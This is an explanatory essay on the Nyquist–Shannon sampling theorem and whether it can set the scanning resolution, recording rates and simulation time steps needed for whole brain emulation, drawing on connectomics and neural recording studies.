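# The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem and the resolution needed for brain emulation

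## The sampling theorem and what a brain emulation must measure

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of reproducing a particular brain in software by scanning it in detail, turning the scan into a computer model, and running the model. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) consider an emulation successful if the model behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain. Their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, is often the starting point for later discussion. They call the process emulation rather than simulation because the model has to reproduce the brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. They think the builders would need the local rules by which the brain's state changes from moment to moment and a database of all the necessary low-level facts about it, but would not need to understand how it produces thought.

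The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, from communications engineering, is one possible basis for deciding how finely the scan must measure. It gives a rate of measurement at which separate readings of a changing quantity determine it completely, including its values between the readings.

### The theorem

A signal is any quantity that varies, such as the voltage on a telephone line or across a cell's membrane. Most signals can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a signal's spectrum describes how much of each frequency the sum contains. A signal's band limit is the highest frequency it contains, and its Nyquist rate is twice its band limit.

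Suppose that a signal f has finite total energy and contains no frequencies at or above B cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). Then its values at moments 1/(2B) seconds apart determine it at every moment, through the formula

f(t) = Σ f(n/2B) · sinc(2Bt − n), summed over every whole number n from −∞ to ∞.

Here t is the time at which the signal is to be reconstructed, n numbers the samples, and f(n/2B) is the measured value of sample n. The function sinc(x) means sin(πx)/(πx), with sinc(0) = 1. Its graph is a central hump with ripples that die away on both sides. Because sinc is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number, the curve for sample n passes through that sample and is zero at the times of all the others. Between samples the curves overlap, and their sum is the original signal. For instance, a signal with no frequencies at or above 500 Hz needs 1,000 samples a second.

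Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, gives an intuition and then a short proof. The intuition is that such a signal cannot move far from its present value in less than half a cycle of its fastest wave, and half a cycle lasts 1/(2B) seconds. For the proof, write the signal in terms of its spectrum F, which is zero outside the band from −B to B:

f(t) = ∫ F(ν) e^(2πiνt) dν, taken from −B to B.

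At t = n/(2B), the integral is, apart from a constant factor, one of the Fourier coefficients of F on that band (the numbers that specify F as a sum of waves). So the samples determine the coefficients, which determine the spectrum, which determines the signal.

The condition "at or above B" excludes waves of frequency exactly B because sampling can miss them. The wave sin(2πBt), sampled at times n/(2B), gives sin(πn), which is zero for every integer n, so its samples are the same as those of silence.

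### Who showed what

The name "Nyquist–Shannon" gives Harry Nyquist more credit than the history supports. In 1928 he showed that the number of separate symbols a telegraph line can carry each second is proportional to the line's bandwidth. In *The Origins of the Sampling Theorem*, Lüke (1999) points out that rebuilding a continuous signal from samples is a different problem, and does not count Nyquist's paper as a source of the theorem.

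The mathematician E. T. Whittaker had come closer in 1915. Whittaker found the one curve through a table of evenly spaced values that has no component with a period shorter than twice the spacing. The formula above gives this curve. *Interpolation and Sampling* (Ferreira, Butzer and colleagues, 2010) classes the work as interpolation, not sampling theory. In 1933 the Russian engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov proved the theorem in a communications setting, together with its converse, that any signal of this form is band-limited. Few engineers elsewhere could read the paper. Shannon's 1949 proof made the result widely known, though Shannon did not claim to be first and called it "common knowledge in the communication art".

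### Aliasing, in time and in space

Take a 900 Hz tone and sample it 1,000 times a second, when it needs more than 1,800. Sample n falls at n/1000 seconds, where the tone has the value

cos(2π · 900n/1000) = cos(2πn − 2π · 100n/1000) = cos(2π · 100n/1000).

The 2πn drops out because a whole number of turns leaves a cosine unchanged, and a 100 Hz tone remains. Both tones produce the samples 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81, −1 and so on, as do tones of 1,100 Hz and 1,900 Hz. With B = 500, the formula turns these samples into a clean 100 Hz tone, even though the original tone was different. This is aliasing, the appearance of a false slow pattern in a signal sampled too sparsely.

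Herbert Raabe, a German engineer, worked out where the false tones fall. By 1939 he had built a telephone system that sent several calls down one line by sampling each in turn. Ferreira and Higgins (2011) set out the derivation in *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*. Sampling a tone of frequency f at a rate r creates false tones at r − f, r + f, 2r − f, 2r + f and so on. A filter can remove them if the lowest, r − f, is above the real tone, which requires f to be less than r/2. If r is 1,000 samples per second and f is 900 Hz, the lowest false tone is at 100 Hz, far below the real tone.

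Aliasing from sparse sampling does more harm than simple loss of detail, because it spoils the slow parts of a record as well as the fast parts. If the original sound also contained a real 100 Hz tone, the false one would add to it, and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

The variable t in the theorem can be a distance instead of a time. A pattern that repeats every p units of length has a spatial frequency of 1/p, and capturing it takes samples less than p/2 apart. For stripes, p is the width of a dark stripe plus the light gap beside it. Stripes that repeat every 40 nanometres (billionths of a metre) therefore need samples less than 20 nanometres apart. Sampled every 30 nanometres, they appear to repeat every 120 nanometres. This is the spatial version of the 100 Hz tone, and the same effect causes the shimmering bands on a striped shirt on television. *The Shannon Sampling Theorem*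 (Jerri, 1977) reviews the extension to several variables. On a rectangular grid the rule applies along each direction separately, so halving the spacing in all three directions of a solid block multiplies the number of samples by eight.

### What exact recovery requires

The formula sums over infinitely many samples, but any real recording is finite. The resulting error is usually small. A sample k places away from the moment being reconstructed contributes at most about 1/(πk) of its own value, which is 0.3 per cent at a distance of 100 samples, so most of the error is near the ends of the recording.

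The formula also assumes exact values, whereas every instrument rounds its readings and adds noise. With evenly spaced samples, the error in the rebuilt curve stays in proportion to the errors in the samples. Ferreira and Higgins state that the energy of a band-limited signal equals the sum of its squared samples, multiplied by the sample spacing. Since the formula is linear, the same relation holds for errors, so the error in the rebuilt curve has the same energy as the errors in the samples. Errors matter more when the spacing is uneven. Shannon warned that where samples bunch together, they must be very accurate for a good reconstruction.

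A strict band limit is the hardest condition to meet, because any signal of finite extent contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Band-limited signals are so smooth that their values over any interval, however short, determine their values everywhere else, so one that was zero before the recording began would have to be zero forever. For example, a pulse that switches on, stays level for T seconds and switches off has a spectrum shaped like sinc(νT), where ν is frequency. About 90 per cent of its energy lies below the frequency 1/T and about 95 per cent below 2/T, with the rest spread over all higher frequencies.

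Shannon acknowledged that a signal cannot be strictly limited in both bandwidth and duration, but its spectrum can be kept inside a band while the signal is made very small, though not zero, outside a chosen interval. A signal of bandwidth B hertz that lasts about T seconds can then be described with about 2BT numbers. Shannon's example, an hour of television with a bandwidth of 5 million hertz, takes about 36 billion numbers.

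When a signal has no band limit, engineers use a low-pass filter before sampling to remove the frequencies above half the sampling rate. The samples then determine the filtered signal. Vetterli, Marziliano and Blu (2002), in *Sampling Signals With Finite Rate of Innovation*, note that an ideal filter yields the best band-limited approximation to the original, meaning the one with the least error energy. The filter discards fine detail, but it also prevents that detail from appearing in the samples as false lower frequencies. Filtering after sampling cannot remove these false frequencies, because they produce the same samples as real ones.

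Compact-disc audio is sampled 44,100 times a second. People hear up to about 20,000 Hz, which calls for a rate of about 40,000, and the margin leaves room for real filters, which cut off gradually. The designers could accept the loss of higher frequencies because they knew what human ears can detect. That knowledge can't be derived from the theorem, and without it nobody can tell whether the error from filtering is small enough not to matter.

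### When fewer samples will do

Sampling faster than the Nyquist rate is sufficient to recover a band-limited signal exactly, but it is not always necessary. Blu, Dragotti and colleagues (2008) remark in *Sparse Sampling* that engineers know exact recovery doesn't require a signal to be band-limited but seldom use this. Recovering a signal from fewer samples requires knowing something else about it in advance.

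Knowing which frequencies are in use is one such advantage. A radio signal that occupies only the band from 100 to 102 million hertz has a Nyquist rate of 204 million samples a second, but 4 million are enough. Landau (1967), in *Necessary Density Conditions for Sampling and Interpolation of Certain Entire Functions*, proved that in any number of dimensions, the average density of samples cannot be lower than the total extent of the occupied spectrum, counting both positive and negative frequencies. For the radio signal, that is 2 million hertz on each side of zero, or 4 million in all.

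Landau's minimum rate applies to stable sampling, in which signals that differ appreciably always have samples that differ appreciably. Landau noted that without stability, sets of points can determine a signal uniquely at densities unrelated to its occupied spectrum, but the slightest error may then ruin the recovery. Mishali and Eldar (2007), in *Blind Multi-Band Signal Reconstruction*, proved that someone who knows how much of the spectrum is occupied, but not which parts, needs twice Landau's rate, or the Nyquist rate if that is lower. In that case, knowing that more than half the spectrum is occupied gives no saving over the Nyquist rate.

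Sparse signals, which a few non-zero numbers can describe, offer another way to take fewer samples. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, took a standard medical test image made of flat patches and measured its spectrum along 22 radial lines, with 512 samples on each. In places the sampling rate was almost 50 times lower than the Nyquist rate. From all the images that agreed with those measurements, they picked the one with the least total variation, roughly the smallest sum of jumps between neighbouring pixels, and it matched the original exactly. They sampled the image's spectrum, as some medical scanners do, rather than individual points in the image.

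The choice of measurements also matters. In one counterexample from Candes and colleagues, a signal of N values consists of equal spikes spaced √N apart. With N = 10,000, the signal has 100 spikes, and its spectrum is zero except at 100 frequencies. Measuring only the other 9,900 would give all zeros. Candes and colleagues choose frequencies at random to make such a failure very unlikely.

Vetterli and colleagues study signals that have unlimited bandwidth but can be described completely by a few parameters. A repeating train of K infinitely brief pulses has 2K unknowns per period, the position and height of each pulse. Their method blurs the train with a low-pass filter and takes at least 2K samples per period. The samples give some of the signal's Fourier coefficients. Solving an equation built from those coefficients gives the pulse positions, and linear equations then give the heights.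 In their example, 32 samples recovered 8 pulses to the limit of the computer's precision. The method is not guaranteed to work if the signal isn't made of such pulses.

### The argument applied to a brain

The theorem suggests that emulating a brain requires measuring it at least twice as finely as the smallest and fastest features that matter. Sandberg and Bostrom do not make this argument, and their roadmap never mentions the theorem. The full argument has four premises.

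1. The structure and activity that matter to a brain's behaviour have a smallest scale, meaning a finest relevant detail in space and a fastest relevant change in time.
2. That smallest scale acts as a band limit.
3. Sampling twice as finely as that scale captures everything relevant.
4. What the samples capture is enough to run the brain, that is, to build a model that behaves as the original would.

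## How fine a brain scan must be in space

The finest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres (nm) across or less, as are the necks of dendritic spines, the small knobs on a neuron's receiving branches where most excitatory synapses sit. Sandberg and Bostrom write that resolving these thinnest parts of a neuron takes imaging at about 5 nm, which they qualify in their chapter on scanning as "at least in two directions". The consensus at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap was 5×5×50 nm, meaning that each voxel, or volume element of the image, would be 5 nm across in two directions and 50 nm deep.

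The voxel is 5 nm wide, a tenth of the 50 nm width of the thinnest axon, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not derive this factor of ten. They may have chosen it because ten samples across an axon would be enough to draw its outline. In the third direction the factor is one, since the voxel is 50 nm deep.

The roadmap also uses "resolution" both for the size of a voxel and for the smallest separation at which an instrument can distinguish two things. To show two lines 5 nm apart as separate, a scan needs a sample on each line and another in the gap between them, so the samples can be at most 2.5 nm apart. If 5 nm means resolution in the second sense, the scan needs four times as many voxels as in the roadmap's estimate.

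### Widths, periods and edges

The sampling argument would replace the factor of ten with a factor of two, which gives a resolution of 25 nm for a 50 nm axon. This relies on the second premise, that the smallest relevant detail acts as a band limit. But the theorem bases the sample spacing on half the shortest period in the signal, and the 50 nm figure is the axon's width rather than a period.

If parallel axons 50 nm wide lie in a row with 20 nm between neighbours, the average gap between brain cells that Sandberg and Bostrom give, the pattern repeats every 70 nm. A sample spacing just under 35 nm is enough to capture the repeat, but only as a smooth ripple. Capturing the edges of the axons also requires shorter waves, with periods of 35 nm, 23 nm, 17.5 nm and so on without end.

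The cross-section of a single axon is roughly a rectangular pulse 50 nm wide, not a repeating pattern, so the earlier figures for a pulse in time apply here too. With an ideal filter, samples 25 nm apart keep about 90 per cent of the pulse's energy, samples 12.5 nm apart about 95 per cent, and samples 5 nm apart about 98 per cent. No spacing keeps all of it, and the percentage that is enough can't be derived from the mathematics.

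Cell membranes are only a few nanometres thick and have abrupt edges, and brain tissue has even finer structure, down to individual atoms. It therefore has no band limit at any scale a scan could reach, so it does not satisfy the second premise.

### The blur of the instrument

Images of tissue are another matter, because every microscope blurs. A light microscope passes no detail above a certain spatial frequency, so its image has a band limit even though the specimen has none. SVI's *The Nyquist rate*, a guide from a maker of microscopy software, gives the largest safe sample spacing for an ordinary fluorescence microscope as

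λ / (4n sin α).

Here λ is the wavelength of the light the specimen emits, n is the refractive index of the medium in front of the lens, and α is half the angle of the cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 500 nm and a good lens (n sin α = 1.3), the spacing is 96 nm, whatever the structure of the specimen.

Many microscopists space their samples at half the instrument's resolution. SVI warns that this rule of thumb is not exactly correct and sometimes gives too few samples. Confocal microscopes, for example, use a pinhole to block out-of-focus light. They double the highest frequency that gets through but improve the resolution only about 1.4 times, because the finest detail arrives very faintly. In theory they need samples about 50 nm apart, but SVI considers 80 nm defensible in practice because almost nothing gets through above 60 per cent of the cut-off.

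The theorem specifies how densely to sample an image of known sharpness, but not how sharp the image must be. If a microscope blurs everything finer than a micrometre, sampling its image every 400 nm can satisfy the theorem and still show no thin axons. Making the microscope sharper without sampling more closely causes aliasing.

Indiana University's *nyquist limit* notes that some electron microscopists casually call the resolution limit set by pixel size the "Nyquist limit". Pixels 10 nm wide cannot record a pattern that repeats more often than every 20 nm, but this loose usage hides the fact that the image may be much blurrier than that.

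Thin sections have the opposite problem, too little blur for their spacing. In a transmission electron microscope, the beam passes through a section of tissue and flattens its depth into one picture. Sections 50 nm thick therefore average the tissue over 50 nm of depth and sample it every 50 nm. A pattern that repeats every 70 nm in depth keeps about 35 per cent of its contrast after the averaging, but the samples show it as a false pattern that repeats every 175 nm. An axon 50 nm wide that runs parallel to the cut may appear in only one section, or half in each of two. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* (2016) gives nerve branches thinner than a section as one reason why automated tracing is sensitive to noise.

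### What each choice costs

Anyone who still sets the resolution at half the size of the smallest feature has to choose which feature to use. Sandberg and Bostrom mention two that are smaller than the thinnest axons: the 20 nm gap between cells, and the 2 nm gap at electrical synapses, where channels join two neurons directly. The results of each choice for a 1.4-litre brain are as follows.

| Voxel size (nm) | Reason for it | Number of voxels |
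|---|---|---|
| 25×25×25 | half of a 50 nm axon | 9×10¹⁹ |
| 5×5×50 | workshop consensus | 1.1×10²¹ |
| 10×10×10 | half of the 20 nm gap between cells | 1.4×10²¹ |
| 5×5×5 | a tenth of a 50 nm axon, in every direction | 1.1×10²² |
| 1×1×1 | half of the 2 nm gap at an electrical synapse | 1.4×10²⁴ |

The roadmap gives two different counts of the 5×5×50 nm voxels in a brain, 1.1×10²¹ and 1.4×10²¹. The first matches a brain volume of 1.4 litres, while the second would require 1.75 litres. Shrinking voxels from 25 nm to 1 nm on every side multiplies the count by more than 15,000.

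Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the sustained speed of the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, at 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At the higher speed, one machine would take about 14,000 years to scan a human brain at 25 nm and about 180,000 years at the workshop's setting. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought a machine with 1,000 beams, recording a billion voxels a second, could be built within ten years.

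### How connectomics chooses a voxel size

Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers in connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, typically cite 10 to 20 nm per voxel as the resolution needed to see synapses properly. They support this with the sizes of the structures involved: 200 to 800 nm for a synapse, 20 to 30 nm for the cleft inside it, about 50 nm for the thinnest axons and about 2 nm for the gap at an electrical synapse. Sampling that 2 nm gap at half its width would take 1 nm voxels, so the 10 to 20 nm requirement cannot be set by the smallest structure listed.

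To compare microscopes, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) assumed in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that tracing neurons is possible with cubic voxels smaller than 18 nm, or with voxels smaller than 13×13×46 nm. They based this on several groups that had traced neurons at similar sizes. Many studies don't report resolution, so they used voxel size instead, and they caution that it is a best-case stand-in. Contrast, noise, even staining, well-preserved tissue and the tracing software also affect whether anyone can follow a neuron. They calculate that the raw images of a human brain, at 18 nm and one byte per voxel, would fill about 206 exabytes (billion billion bytes).

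No one appears to have published a derivation of an emulation requirement from the Nyquist criterion. The nearest thing in brain imaging is the use of voxels half as wide as a microscope's blur. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used expansion microscopy, which embeds tissue in a gel and swells it so that a light microscope can separate finer details. Their microscope resolves about 280 nm sideways and 730 nm in depth. Swelling the tissue 16-fold improves this to about 20 nm and 50 nm at the tissue's original scale. They say that sampling adequately at this resolution requires voxels of about 10×10×25 nm.

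They then tested whether such images were good enough to trace. Some neurons in their mice made a fluorescent protein, which revealed the true path of each axon. Two people who could not see that signal traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in all, and followed a wrong path once, a rate of 1.1 errors per millimetre. One error is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate an axon 10 centimetres long would have about 110 errors. In a similar test on dendrites, the tracers correctly identified 259 of 289 spines.

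Automated tracing left 413 false breaks in a test set of 99 axons and dendrites, and a second program that joins fragments cut these to 31. To find excitatory synapses, Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins on both sides of the junction and used software to match the pairs. The software scored 0.90, where 1 means no missed or false detections. A related method, which predicts the proteins' positions from the shape of the tissue, stayed about as accurate when they changed the spacing in depth.

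Electron microscopes usually record smaller voxels. Collins and colleagues list two systems from 2024, with voxels of 4×4×33 nm and 3.6×3.6×45 nm. The first imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 326 days. Expert reviewers still spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the automated tracing, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells. Tavakoli and colleagues report automated tracing with accuracy comparable to that of the best electron microscopy, using voxels more than twice the volume of those in the human dataset. Their test volumes were small, but the comparison suggests that smaller voxels alone don't make tracing accurate.

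X-ray microscopes can image thicker pieces of tissue, so fewer cuts are needed. In *Dense neuronal reconstruction through X-ray holographic nano-tomography*, Kuan, Phelps and colleagues change the voxel size and field of view by moving the sample relative to the focus and the detector. Zanichelli and colleagues credit this 2020 work with dense reconstruction of fly and mouse tissue at a resolution below 100 nm. Later laboratory work reached below 40 nm, fine enough to see individual synapses. A separate project, SYNAPSE, plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays at 300 nm to map where cells lie and where long fibres run, which doesn't require seeing synapses.

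Some features need no fine voxels because a label can reveal them. Tavakoli and colleagues located electrical junctions between astrocytes, a type of support cell, by staining a protein that forms the channels. Their microscope could not resolve the 2 nm gap, but it could show where the stained protein was. (No increase in sharpness would reveal the identity of an unlabelled molecule, so some of what an emulation may need lies outside this whole discussion.)

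### How much error is tolerable

The theorem guarantees exact recovery, whereas connectomics researchers accept some errors and decide how many to correct. *Autoproof* (2025) describes guaranteeing the correctness of an entire automated tracing as intractable at current data sizes. Projects instead aim for a chosen level of completeness, measured, for example, by the share of connections that belong to recognisable neurons.

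The tolerable level of tracing error depends on the use. In *RoboEM* (2024), Schmidt and colleagues ran the same analyses on an uncorrected connectome and on two corrected versions. Their maximum estimate of the share of paired connections that might reflect learning was 20 per cent before correction and 19 to 20 per cent after. But the share of axons that they classed as excitatory rose from 75 per cent to between 84 and 87 per cent, and they could detect the preference of some inhibitory axons for particular targets only after correcting the tracing.

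Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that simple measures of a whole network settle towards stable values as proofreading proceeds, and they propose using this to decide when to stop. This is weak reassurance for an emulation, which would run on the individual connections, because a network's overall statistics can be right while many of its connections are wrong.

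These studies vary the amount of correction but do not change the images. To test the effect of voxel size directly, researchers could image one block of tissue at very high resolution, blur and downsample the images in steps, and count the tracing errors at each step.

Compression results suggest that the images contain more data than tracing needs. Collins and colleagues cite an algorithm by Li and colleagues that compressed electron microscope data up to 128-fold without significantly harming later tracing. This doesn't mean a scanner could take 128 times fewer samples, because the algorithm works from the full image, whereas a scanner's sample positions must be chosen before anyone knows what lies between them.

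### Prior knowledge and selective scanning

Sampling below the Nyquist rate requires outside knowledge about the signal, and neuroanatomists have a good deal of it. They know that neurons are continuous, branching cells with characteristic shapes. *Quantitative neuroanatomy for connectomics in Drosophila* describes how experts use a cell's large-scale form to resolve ambiguities that novices and algorithms cannot resolve from local detail. Because the same neurons recur from one fruit fly to the next, experts can also check a large branch against its counterpart in another fly.

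Zanichelli and colleagues describe software that does something similar. Their 2025 system, PATHFINDER, proposes many ways of assembling a neuron from fragments, then uses a separate model to judge which of the resulting shapes are plausible. They report that it made human correction up to 84 times as fast on high-quality images.

Genetic labels can also help to trace neurons. If each neuron carries its own combination of marker proteins, a tracer can recognise it on both sides of a damaged or blurred region. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, report that their labels improved tracing accuracy in a pilot study of mouse hippocampus imaged with simple light microscopes. However, two neurons can have the same label. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25 markers, each present or absent, about 10 million neurons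 in a human brain would have the same label as another neuron with which they share a synapse. A tracer could tell some of these apart by their positions.

None of this carries the guarantee that the theorem gives for band-limited signals. A program that fills gaps with the most plausible shape will be least accurate where a neuron is unusual. This matters particularly for emulation because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, departures from the standard pattern may be what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

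Scanning can also take less time if only the necessary parts are imaged at full resolution. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of tracing a circuit in 10 cubic millimetres of visual cortex. At 5×5×50 nm, the block contains 8×10¹⁵ voxels, which they estimate would take about 200 years to record at a million voxels a second. If the slices are preserved on tape, a researcher could scan the whole block coarsely in a few days, then select neurons and trace only those at full resolution. This might require imaging only a thousandth of the volume, which would take a few months. Methods that destroy each layer as they image it must record everything at full resolution, because no layer can be imaged again.

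*Analysis of smart imaging runtime* (2025) describes an automated version. An electron microscope makes a quick, noisy scan, a neural network predicts which regions need more detail, and the microscope rescans those slowly. Most of the saving comes from spending less time on each sample in unimportant regions. If the first scan also spaces its samples more widely, it needs enough blur to match that spacing, or aliasing could disguise the thin fibres that the network must detect.

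Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a tenth of a human brain's volume might need the finest imaging, with coarser scans for the interiors of cell bodies and for white matter, the bundles of long fibres that link distant regions. A thousand of the 1,000-beam microscopes they hope for could then scan the whole brain in under four years. This estimate assumes that an emulation needs no fine detail from the other nine-tenths.

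## How fine measurement and simulation must be in time and precision

A scan of preserved tissue captures structure, but a working model must also change over time as the brain would. Discussions of emulation often confuse three quantities: how often to record a living brain's activity, how precisely to preserve the times at which neurons fire, and how short to make a simulation's time step (the simulated time that passes in each update). They are easy to confuse because common estimates for all three are around a millisecond (ms) or less. The sampling theorem applies directly only to how often to record.

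### How often to record

Neurons signal mainly through spikes, brief pulses in the voltage across the cell membrane. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) takes a spike to last about 2 ms. Its fastest part, the rise, takes about 0.25 ms, according to *High-Speed Optical Microscopy for Neural Voltage Imaging* (Wang, Sims and colleagues, 2025). Engineers often estimate a pulse's bandwidth as 0.35 divided by its rise time, which gives 1,400 Hz, so tracing the shape of a spike takes roughly 3,000 samples a second. This figure is approximate because the membrane weakens faster changes progressively more, with no sharp cut-off.

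Detecting spikes requires a lower sampling rate than tracing their shape. Marblestone and colleagues choose 1,000 samples a second, which is enough to separate the spikes of neurons that fire up to about 500 times a second and to time them to about a millisecond. Researchers who image voltage usually take more than 300 frames a second and prefer 1,000 or more.

Neuropixels probes, silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, routinely apply the theorem. *Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings* describes how these probes split their signal in two. A filter removes frequencies above 1,000 Hz from the slow part, and the probe samples what remains 2,500 times a second, which leaves a margin above the Nyquist rate of 2,000. The probe samples the part containing spikes 30,000 times a second, because one electrode often picks up several neurons and software needs the detailed shapes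 of their spikes to tell them apart.

In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many spikes are lost when sampling is slower. They used an indicator, a protein whose fluorescence changes with voltage. Their microscope swept through 30 layers of the brain 200.8 times a second and lit each layer for 40 microseconds per sweep. Since the indicator reacts and recovers in about half a millisecond, its response to a spike could start and end in the 5 ms between flashes. When they recorded one layer 1,000 times a second and kept only every fifth frame, they lost 30 per cent of the spikes on average.

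They then simulated a slower indicator, which takes about 2.6 ms to react and 4.3 ms to recover, and 99.7 per cent of the spikes remained after the same thinning. The slow protein acts as a low-pass filter before sampling. It stretches each spike so that a frame is almost certain to capture it, but this loses detail about the spike's shape.

Calcium indicators, which brighten when calcium enters an active neuron, are slower still. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a fast recent one takes about 40 ms to lose half its brightness. Calcium imaging also misses most voltage changes too small to cause a spike and cannot show inhibition pushing the voltage below its resting level. A faster camera would not recover these signals, because the indicator does not register them.

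The table gives some of the largest recordings by each method. The electrode count comes from *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, in which Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two new probes at once.

| Method | Where | Neurons at once | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | mouse, many regions | 1,139 on average | 30,000 (usual for Neuropixels) |
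| Calcium imaging | mouse cortex | up to 1 million | 2 |
| Calcium imaging | mouse visual cortex | about 75,000 | 6 to 10 |
| Voltage imaging | mouse cortex | over 300 | 400 |
| Voltage imaging | larval zebrafish brain | 12,935 to 19,039 | 200.8 |

The zebrafish recordings cover up to a quarter of the animal's neurons. As of 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once with single-spike resolution. During brain surgery on people, researchers have used Neuropixels probes to record about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a recording of every neuron in a human brain "permanently out of reach".

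### The data rate and the physical limits

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Recording one bit per neuron, spike or no spike, 1,000 times a second would produce 86 trillion bits, or about 11 terabytes, every second. That is nearly an exabyte a day. After about seven months, the recording would be larger than the 206 exabytes of raw images from a whole-brain scan at 18 nm.

Marblestone and colleagues, who make the same calculation for a mouse, doubt that one bit would be enough to distinguish spikes from noise. They think 10-bit samples taken 10,000 times a second would be more realistic, which multiplies the human figure by 100. On the other hand, spike trains are compressible. If p is the chance of a spike in any one millisecond, and each millisecond is independent of the others, the information per neuron is

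H = 1000 · [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits per second.

A neuron that fires five times a second has p = 0.005 and H = 45, so compression could shrink its record about 20-fold. At 500 spikes a second, p is 0.5 and H is 1,000, so compression could not shrink the record.

Heat, light and space limit neural recording more than data does. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain can absorb about 40 milliwatts before it warms by 2 °C. Divided among 75 million neurons, that leaves about half a nanowatt per neuron for sensing and transmitting. Brain tissue scatters visible light within a fraction of a millimetre. Infrared methods that reach deeper need about 10,000 times as much laser power per cell, according to Wang, Sims and colleagues. Electrodes displace tissue, and Marblestone and colleagues assume that a recorder should take up no more than 1 per cent of the brain's volume.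 They concluded in 2013 that every existing method would need to improve by orders of magnitude to record a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about 100-fold since 2008.

### Describing spikes by their times

Vetterli and colleagues recovered trains of idealised, infinitely brief spikes from few samples, even though such signals have unlimited bandwidth. If a neuron fires five times a second, its idealised spike train has ten unknowns a second, the time and height of each spike. Engineers call this count the rate of innovation, and *Multichannel Sampling of Pulse Streams at the Rate of Innovation* (2010) identifies it as the lowest sampling rate that allows perfect recovery. In principle, about ten well-chosen samples a second could therefore replace thousands for this neuron.

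Noise weakens this result. *Performance Bounds and Design Criteria for Estimating Finite Rate of Innovation Signals* (2010) notes that sampling some noisy signals faster than their rate of innovation substantially improves recovery. But sampling a band-limited signal above its Nyquist rate gives no benefit if all the noise enters before sampling. A list of spike times also omits the drift and fluctuations of real membrane voltage between spikes.

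A simpler way to use the same idea is to detect each spike at the electrode and transmit only its time. Marblestone and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 bits per spike, so a neuron firing five times a second would send at most 100 bits a second instead of 1,000. The detector would still have to monitor the voltage closely enough to detect each spike.

### What a preserved brain leaves out

Preserved tissue records a single moment. A finer scan adds spatial detail but no samples in time, so no one can use the theorem to recover earlier activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the loss to include any memories held only in ongoing firing, and perhaps calcium levels and the recent state of synapses. They think the likely result is amnesia for the period just before the scan. Patients have kept their identities after comas and after near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.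 Sandberg and Bostrom therefore rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs the brain's activity at the moment of scanning.

The same structure could behave differently depending on how strong its synapses are and how easily its neurons fire. Recordings can still help to set those values and test the finished model. In an interview with Muehlhauser, Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop, agreed that the activity itself is probably unnecessary but said that measuring how the parts respond may well be needed. Researchers may not need such recordings from the person being emulated if they can learn general rules from animals for inferring function from structure, but no one has yet shown that they can.

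### How exactly to keep spike times

How accurately spike times must be recorded and simulated depends on how neurons use them. If only the average firing rate matters, shifting a spike by several milliseconds does little harm. Sandberg and Bostrom give two reasons to think that finer timing matters. People recognise images too quickly for their neurons to average many spikes, and some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision finer than 5 ms. They call it "probably conservative" to assume that an emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms, but acknowledge that the evidence for exact timing is incomplete.

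This range is a tolerance for error in spike times, not the spacing between samples. If a recorder stores one bit per millisecond, placing each spike in the middle of its millisecond gives an error of up to 0.5 ms. If it stores the filtered waveform instead, the samples determine the curve between them, so software can locate the peak much more finely than the sample spacing, to a precision limited by noise. Comparing spike times between neurons also requires synchronised clocks, and Marblestone and colleagues suggest that measurements in different parts of the brain should agree to within 0.1 to 0.2 ms.

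### Time steps and compartments

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating the brain in steps of 0.1 ms, roughly the time an ion channel takes to open. Ion channels are pores in the neuron's membrane, and the currents through them produce the spike. A model that tracked individual channels and enzymes would need steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter.

They also mention a numerical reason for short steps: the equations for a spike are stiff, meaning that they combine very fast changes with much slower ones. Suppose a quantity x decays towards zero with a time constant τ of 0.1 ms. The simplest method calculates the rate of change at the start of each step and applies it for the whole step Δt:

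x(next) = x(now) · (1 − Δt/τ).

With a step of 0.25 ms, the factor in brackets is −1.5. Starting from 1, the simulation produces −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 and so on, growing without limit while the real quantity decays to zero. The method is stable only if Δt is less than 2τ. This factor of two comes from the method, not from Nyquist's theorem. Another method, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step, divides x by 1 + Δt/τ and is stable at any step length. It can still be inaccurate. After one step of 0.25 ms it gives 0.29, while the correct value is 0.08.

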